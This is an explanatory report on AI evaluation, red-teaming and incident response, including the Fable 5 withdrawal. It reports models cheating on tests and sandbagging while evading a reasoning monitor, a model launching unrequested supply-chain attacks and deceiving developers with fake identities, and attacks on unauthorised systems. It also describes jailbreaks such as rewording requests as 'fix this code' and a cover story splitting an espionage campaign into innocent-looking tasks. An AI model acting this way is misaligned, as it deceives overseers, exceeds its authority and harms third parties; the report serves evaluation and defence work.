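Evaluators can reduce under-elicitation by using more computing power, and AISI has found that raising the limit on it changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. More computing power helps less if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read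 the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that the model's published scores are too low. But it does make a low score weaker evidence that Astra lacks a capability. Evaluators could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's clean reasoning as a sign that the model had tried, but they can no longer rely much on that sign with Astra.

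Scores can also be too high. A model may find the answer key or exploit a fault in the test instead of solving the task. AISI calls this cheating and found attempts at it in every model it checked. The models didn't reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Evaluators therefore need to review what the model did as well as count the tasks it solved, much as red teams need to check apparent jailbreaks for empty answers.

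### One set of tasks, three scores

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs the same 100 tasks, each a step in a cyberattack, under three conditions and gets three very different scores.

| Share solved | Safeguards | How the tasks are put to the model | Activity | Wrong conclusion from this score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Off | Evaluators give it tools, time and repeated attempts | Capability evaluation | Any customer can get this much help |
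| 2% | On | A user asks plainly | Routine check of the safeguards | The model lacks the ability |
| 35% | On | A skilled attacker works within a fixed budget | Red-teaming | The model is mediocre at the tasks, or no attacker could get more |

The 2% figure is the most likely to mislead, because it comes from the finished product and sounds realistic. It describes what happens when someone asks for help with a break-in and gives up at the first refusal. But nobody tried to get past the safeguards, so it is hardly a red-team result, even if the developer calls it one in a press release.

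The 35% solved under attack is hard to interpret without the 80% solved with safeguards off. Comparing the two shows that the attacker recovered 44% of what the model could do, and that the safeguards blocked the rest at that budget. If a second model solved 36% with its safeguards off and the same 35% under attack, its safeguards would have blocked almost nothing.

Both errors described above affect the 45-point gap between 80% and 35%. If the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability, the true gap is wider. If the red team missed a good attack, the true gap is narrower. A developer that cites the gap as a measure of how strong its safeguards are is assuming that neither error occurred.

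A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so blocked requests may not account for the whole gap between what the model can do and what an attacker gets from it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) compares jailbroken answers with those of a model without safeguards. In a public challenge, people tried to get past classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic scored the successful answers for detail, and scored the unsafeguarded model's answers in the same way. The unsafeguarded model did better on seven of the eight questions, and the jailbroken answers averaged about 69% of its score across all eight. Some of that shortfall is an artefact of the challenge, as Anthropic acknowledges, because contestants moved on once they had a passing answer, while a real attacker would have kept going.

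### What a model does without being asked

A model's propensity is what it would do if nobody asked it to attack anything, and none of the three scores measures this. Evaluators measure it by giving the model a legitimate task, leaving a harmful shortcut available, and counting how often the model takes it.

AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nothing in the task called for a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in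 none. In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers, or posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In an earlier round of AISI's testing, which OpenAI reported in its system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. This is a fair reason for developers to write clearer instructions, but 2 in 500 is still a lot for a model that runs millions of tasks, if those tasks resemble the test, and nobody knows how many do.

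The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own experiment. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no authority to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Both experiments had the cyber safeguards off and gave the models a hard task with an illegitimate way round it, yet Astra looks much worse than its predecessor in one and much better in the other. Which model is safer therefore depends on the scenario, and a propensity figure from one scenario can't safely be applied to another.

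The same planted system also shows the difference between propensity and capability. For a later test of its monitoring, OpenAI needed examples of Astra attacking the system. Astra didn't do this on its own, so OpenAI told it to, and it broke in. An evaluator who had seen only that Astra made no attacks on its own might have concluded that it was unable to break in.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, which weakens propensity tests but mostly doesn't affect capability tests. AISI calls this the main limitation of its result. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no real person could be hurt, the 29.2% result would overstate the danger. Suspicion can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned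 being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and therefore thought that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### What people can do with the model

Even if a model can produce instructions for a task and a jailbreak gets it to do so, someone still has to carry them out, and uplift studies measure how well people do that.

The best evidence for biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They had 153 novices attempt tasks in a physical laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 language models and the others with only the internet. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they could not choose a flattering outcome afterwards. The main outcome was finishing the core series of tasks,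 which 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

By then, the best models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Such tests don't measure manual skill, or whether a beginner knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer. Counting jailbreaks could not have revealed this result, because the number of requests that get through doesn't show whether a novice can use the replies. For the same reason, uplift is a useful measure of how serious a jailbreak is.

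But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. If the groups were nearly equal in size, about four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough calculation from those numbers suggests that the models could have lowered the success rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six, and a rise of six would almost double it. Nearly everyone failed, with or without a model, so the main outcome could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at teaching.

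The trial is still a reason for caution about scores on written tests of laboratory skill. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four troubleshooting thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as able to give novices meaningful help, while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Acting on the written tests in the meantime is sensible, since a laboratory trial takes months and a developer can't undo a release that went wrong. But the classification assumes a link between test scores and real ability that did not appear in the only large public trial.

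### How thresholds connect the activities

Under company safety frameworks, a developer must add stronger safeguards if evaluators find that a model has reached a capability threshold. A red team then tests whether those safeguards are good enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks list the safeguards that each threshold requires, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

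In Anthropic's 2025 report, the capability threshold shaped how the safeguards were tested. The threshold, then called CBRN-3, was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic expected such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that worked once would be of little use to them, so the safeguards mainly had to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. The public challenge therefore had eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

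Deciding whether that is good enough takes judgement. Anthropic's standard required the safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, which Anthropic took to mean "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, with no numerical target. It decided that its safeguards qualified, but noted that the challenge had tested earlier classifiers and that the ones in use were smaller. Fifty hours is a serious obstacle for someone working alone, but a much smaller one for others if the person who succeeds posts the method online, so Anthropic's plan includes watching public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

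Anthropic has since moved to two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel and potentially far more destructive weapons for more capable groups. The two levels call for different red-teaming. A novice needs long guidance, but a team of specialists might need only a few good answers, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that its protection was weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

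A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level, if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. By September it had stronger evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included a case in which the model took over a computer through a flaw in its browser when the browser opened a file.

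Because testing can under-elicit a model's capabilities, it is sensible for a developer to apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, even if the doubt comes from weak testing. If the developer instead waited for proof that the model was dangerous, every weakness in its testing would delay the safeguards. Anthropic applied the same rule to CBRN-3 in its 2025 report.

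OpenAI says that safeguards for a model at the Critical level must stop both misuse by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Because of the second requirement, the release decision depends partly on the model's propensity to take such actions, which a red team will not test if it only imitates malicious users.

The red-team results for Astra are mostly comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against both. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, High. Being harder to attack than a less dangerous model doesn't show that Astra's safeguards are good enough for the damage it could do. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what success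 rate OpenAI considers tolerable at the Critical level, and for what attack budget.

### When one exercise is both

The two overlap most often when experts probe a model for dangerous knowledge. For example, a virologist may spend several days questioning a model to find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of expert red-teaming as a method of capability evaluation, but what it measures depends on the version of the model being tested. If the model has no safeguards, the test measures the model's knowledge, whereas if the virologist has the finished product and rewords each refused question until something works, it mainly measures the safeguards.

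Measuring capabilities is hard to separate from attacking safeguards when a model that still has its refusal training gives a vague answer. The evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its refusal training is suppressing it. Rewording the question may produce a better answer, but then the same prompt has served as both elicitation and a jailbreak. Evaluators can resolve much of this ambiguity by marking each failure as a refusal or a wrong answer and putting the failed questions to a version of the model without safeguards.

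"Safeguards off" is ambiguous because a product has several layers of safeguards. Two results described as "without safeguards" may come from quite different systems, one that refuses many requests and one that refuses none. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version, to see how well the model's own training resisted attack. Those tests are still red-teaming, but the results should look worse than the full product's would. AISI also disabled the classifiers when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on a cyber range, and OpenAI says this was to measure "underlying capability". Removing a layer can put outsiders at risk if the test environment is not sealed, as several evaluations in 2026 showed.

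## How does a company respond to abuse of a live AI system?

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early framework for incident response at AI companies, when most public research dealt with testing models before release. The framework has four stages taken from computer security: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

Microsoft's *Incident response for AI* (2026) describes current practice for a wider range of harms than catastrophic risks, and argues that most of the old security routine still works. The main difference is in diagnosis. Ordinary software gives the same bad output for the same input, so engineers can find the defect, patch it and prove that the patch works. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the cause of a bad answer may be a combination of the model's training, the user's earlier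 messages and a document the model looked up.

### Incidents, hazards and who handles them

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has used it is a hazard, but if criminals use it to write ransomware and lock a hospital's files, the attack is an incident.

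Not everyone uses the words this way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two organisations can therefore count different numbers of incidents from the same events. The distinction between an incident and a near miss matters less to a response team, which often has to act before it knows whether anyone has been harmed.

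The team needs to know early whether it is dealing with abuse by a user, misbehaviour by the model or an intrusion into the company, because different staff handle each. When a user abuses a working model, trust and safety staff enforce the rules, and a large developer may also have investigators who track organised groups, as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team does. When a model does harm that its user did not ask for, such as deleting a customer's files, banning the user does not help, and the engineers and researchers responsible for the model have to fix it. When someone breaks into the company to steal model weights or customer data, the security team responds, as it would at a bank.

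Some cases involve more than one of these teams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole the digital keys that businesses use to connect their software to AI services. The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a case like this, the abusive traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, who is also a victim. Trust and safety staff could close the account, but that would also cut off the customer, and someone would still have to tell the customer about the theft.

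### From the first signal to the review

A company may first learn of abuse from a classifier, a user's complaint, an outside researcher, a journalist or the police. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both automated detection and user reports. Microsoft also watches for unusual patterns in a model's output, shifts in classifier scores and odd behaviour after an update. It warns that companies without such monitoring may first hear of an incident from social media.

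Staff then check whether the signal is real. Microsoft published a separate playbook in June 2026 for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats an automatic "jailbreak detected" flag as only a possible attack. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but notes that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern.

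A company can't judge an incident's severity by formula alone. Computer security teams traditionally classify incidents by whether someone exposed data, altered it or made a service unavailable. None of these categories fits a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, and Microsoft warns that staff without a suitable category will file such cases under "other". Severity also depends on who is affected, since a wrong answer about medicine can do far more damage than one in a quiz.

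A company should start containing the abuse before it fully understands the cause. Microsoft puts one person in charge, not necessarily the best technical expert, and encourages staff to raise the alarm early because a false alarm does little harm. Within the first hour, the team tries to reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for the wider pattern and extends these measures to thousands of related items, which requires automation. Changes to classifiers or the model come later and can take longer because the earlier measures have made them less urgent.

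Investigators meanwhile reconstruct who used the system, when, and what data it accessed. To protect ordinary users' privacy, companies often keep few logs, delete them early and remove names, but this also destroys evidence. Microsoft's audit logs for Copilot do not contain the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to use separate tools to get it. Microsoft advises its customers to decide how to balance privacy with the needs of an investigation before an incident occurs.

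Passing one test is weak evidence that a repair worked, because the model's output varies, so Microsoft keeps monitoring the system under varied conditions after each stage. It considers lists of blocked words or inputs useful in an emergency but ineffective in the long run, because attackers adapt.

The company also has to notify people such as victims, customers, other AI developers or the authorities, sometimes within a legal deadline. A review afterwards should establish what the team missed and can supply new cases for the next round of red-teaming. Managers also need to look after staff, who may spend days reviewing violent or exploitative material. Microsoft schedules breaks and handovers during long incidents, partly because exhausted people make worse decisions.

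### Means of containment

A company can contain abuse with measures that range from stopping a single answer to withdrawing the whole model. Broader measures stop more abuse but also affect more innocent users.

| Measure | What it stops | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One harmful answer | The user can reword it |
| Ban an account | Further use of that account | The abuser can open another |
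| Add or tighten a classifier | Similar requests from any account | It blocks some honest users with similar requests |
| Restrict a feature or the rate of use | Abuse that depends on that feature or on speed | Legitimate heavy users lose it too |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Failures that the latest update introduced | Everyone loses the update's improvements |
| Withdraw the model | All use through the company's service | Every customer has to find a replacement |

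O'Brien and colleagues also propose restricting use cases, for example by forbidding high-stakes applications. One of their invented scenarios shows why a company might choose a measure in the middle of the range. A developer raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then find that agents running on the model are being used against a small country's government, and other agents are stealing trade secrets for unknown users. The developer can't ban the users responsible because it doesn't know who they are, so it restores the earlier limit, exempting customers such as emergency services that it had listed in advance. Months later, after identifying the attackers and adding new restrictions, it lifts the limit.

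The exemption works only because the developer prepared it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the right to restrict access into customer contracts and agreeing on fallback systems, since a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm. They acknowledge that a company may hesitate because it could lose money, damage its reputation or face lawsuits while a less careful competitor keeps selling. Companies do withdraw models, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

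Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own machine. The developer cannot see or block requests to that copy and has no logs to investigate. Users can remove any classifier that came with the model, and releasing a safer version does not delete the old copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Tech Policy Press (2024) calls the ability to use these tools on them "minimal or non-existent". The developer can still stop distributing the weights, and a cloud company that runs the model for customers can ban an abuser from its own service, but neither measure stops someone from running a copy they have already downloaded.

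### How the work differs from red-teaming

An incident investigator has to reconstruct someone else's activity from whatever was logged, whereas a red-teamer who breaks a safeguard has a complete record of the attack and can try it again. Delay also matters more than in red-teaming, where it costs some of the budget, because the harm may be continuing. A fraud victim, for example, could lose their savings during the investigation.

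The logs can also show a company how an operation works internally. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which showed OpenAI how they tried to avoid exposure.

A red team counts flaws, while a response team counts accounts or events, and one count can rise without the other. For example, a fraudster might ask a model to translate polite emails about an unpaid invoice. The victims lose money even though no safeguard has failed, since an honest business would ask for the same thing. Fixing every known jailbreak would not stop this fraudster. A serious jailbreak may also exist for a year without anyone using it, and closing the fraudster's account would not fix it.

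### Why most alarms are false

Serious abuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is abusive. That makes 1,000 abusive conversations and 99,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest gives

- 1,000 × 95% = 950 true alarms
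- 99,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are abusive. If the company automatically banned the user behind each flagged conversation, it could ban up to 100,000 innocent people a day. If staff instead spent five minutes reviewing each one, the company would need about 1,050 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

A second stage of review makes the workload manageable. Suppose a slower, more capable model checks the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then receive 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Nearly half the cases they see are real, and about 20 people can do the work. But the system now misses 145 abusive conversations a day instead of 50, because the second stage rejects some that the first caught.

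This assumes that the second stage can correct the first stage's mistakes. If the input to both is only a technical question about a software exploit, neither may be able to distinguish a criminal from a security researcher. The second stage helps more if it has new information, such as the account's history. False flags are not random, and a security researcher who asks about exploits every day may collect dozens. If they were random, an innocent user with 30 conversations would have only about a 4 in a million chance of collecting three or more.

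The company could instead make the first classifier stricter. For true alarms to equal false ones while still catching 95% of abuse, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations, a hundredfold improvement. Simply raising the score needed for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more abuse. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this trade-off in 2023, and the danger that monitoring teams would have more data than they could handle.

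A company can accept more false alarms when its response to each one is mild. Wrongly blocking one answer is a nuisance, wrongly banning an account is worse, and wrongly sending the police to someone's home can be dangerous, so more drastic measures need stronger evidence.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account for breaking its rules on violence but did not tell the police. The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people according to The Decoder. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account belonging to them, despite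 having a system meant to detect banned users who return.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today. The classifier had flagged the account, so the error, if there was one, was in the decision about what to do next. But one terrible case isn't enough to judge where the threshold should be. Outsiders would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without a referral and without violence following. A lower threshold will also lead to more harmless people being reported to the police.

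### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

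The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks that individually looked legitimate, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to copies of Claude. They also claimed to work for security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At peak times it made several requests per second.

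That pace helped expose the operation. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, although the cover story had worked long enough to get the campaign started. The evidence was the pattern across requests. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Waiting to ban all the accounts at once might have revealed more about the attackers, but would have let the intrusions continue. Investigators also used Claude to analyse the large volume of data. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

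Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Because of such errors, a log in which Claude reports a theft does not prove that the theft happened. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it depends on victims and other companies for other evidence.

Outside experts questioned how useful the report was. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Toby Murray argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without such indicators, defenders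 cannot tell whether the same campaign hit them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, but other organisations still had no way to check. Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. Its September 2026 report names a Russian espionage group's malware and includes indicators for it.

Others questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. He also said that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before the attack went any further, and estimated that the same operation would have taken about ten people without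 AI. That large saving in labour is easier to defend than the report's claim that the attack was "largely executed without human intervention".

Anthropic's attribution of the attack to a Chinese state group is harder to judge. As evidence, Klein cited targets that matched Chinese intelligence interests, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and activity during office hours that stopped at weekends and on a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could use a private one, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. Her theory is speculative, but the finding that someone used Claude to break into several organisations does not depend on it or on Anthropic's attribution.

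Anthropic's response ended this campaign, but the company's September 2026 report says that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, now uses the same method. The report also says that free software reproduces much of the framework. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

### What enforcement figures count

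Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the previous six months. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and one person may open many accounts, so the total is not a count of dangerous people. By comparison, an Anthropic study of cyber abuse drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned over the year to March 2026.

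Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals amount to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is the rate of mistaken bans, because someone who runs thousands of spam accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban, and an innocent user may switch to another service instead of appealing. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to re-examine a random sample of bans.

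Child-safety reports are also hard to compare. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same period. The companies have different numbers of users and offer different features, so these totals can't be used to compare abuse per user. OpenAI also said in an earlier report that it may file several reports about one user or piece of content. OpenAI's page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, but gives no total for banned accounts.

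These totals don't measure how much abuse the companies missed, how long abusers were active before detection, or how many came back under another name. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use several AI models at different points in their work. A company can therefore record a successful ban while the same people continue with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

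## What did the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about all three?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, withdrew it three days later to comply with a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. As far as is publicly known, no attacker had used their method. In the OECD's terms, everyone was responding to a hazard, and they disagreed about how large it was.

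### Testing before release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic could therefore measure capabilities on Mythos 5 and test safeguards on Fable 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the capability results with safeguards off. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Mythos 5 completed 78% of the stages on average, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. When the models had to find flaws in open-source software without hints, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. When they only had to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus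 4.8 scored 78.1%. Mythos 5's lead was therefore much larger in building attacks than in reproducing known flaws.

A probe of Fable 5's internal activity screens all traffic, and a second AI system judges anything the probe flags as suspicious. If these safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them.

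Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that red-teamers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff worked for "thousands of hours in total", and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* breaks down much of the testing.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
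|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular, simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours trying to create ransomware | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | A working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, later extended to several harmful steps by an agent, but no complete attack |
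| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns on each task | 5.4% success on mostly simple tasks, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

Total hours are a poor guide to how rigorously the safeguards were tested. AISI made more progress in about two days than the public bounty did in 1,000 hours. 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, and Trajectory Labs had an earlier version of them. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

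In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, but it left this out of its statement three days later. Both accounts are accurate, but the later one makes a universal jailbreak sound more remote than it was, because the team that had come closest had run out of time. Anthropic also said in the launch post that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its monitoring to catch, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help with this. A narrow jailbreak found after release didn't contradict any of these claims.

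### The bypass and the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about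 10 p.m.

The most detailed public description of Amazon's method comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the paper. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The two accounts may describe much the same thing, because a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw.

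Amazon's work was red-teaming except for its timing. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, notes that it remains unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Outsiders can't judge that complaint without knowing how long Anthropic had to respond.

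Whether the bypass was an escaped flaw depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In its view, Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards only for requests within the margin.

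After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. They should let the model fix simple or already identified flaws but block it from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. A request to fix a file could lead to either, and nobody knows which until the model has read the code. A classifier that checks the answer can help if it can tell a hard flaw from an easy one. A red team would have had the same trouble deciding whether "fix this code" was a jailbreak.

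### How serious was the bypass?

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official added that models at that level or above would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure national security agencies were protected. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reports the argument that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

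That last argument is somewhat persuasive. A quick, simple bypass is a reason to suspect that worse ones exist, and so is AISI's partial success before launch. But the same evidence was available when Anthropic released the model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected.

Amazon has explained even less. A spokesperson said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

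Anthropic argued that the model had done routine defensive work. To support this, the company in effect ran a capability evaluation, using weaker models as the baseline for uplift. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

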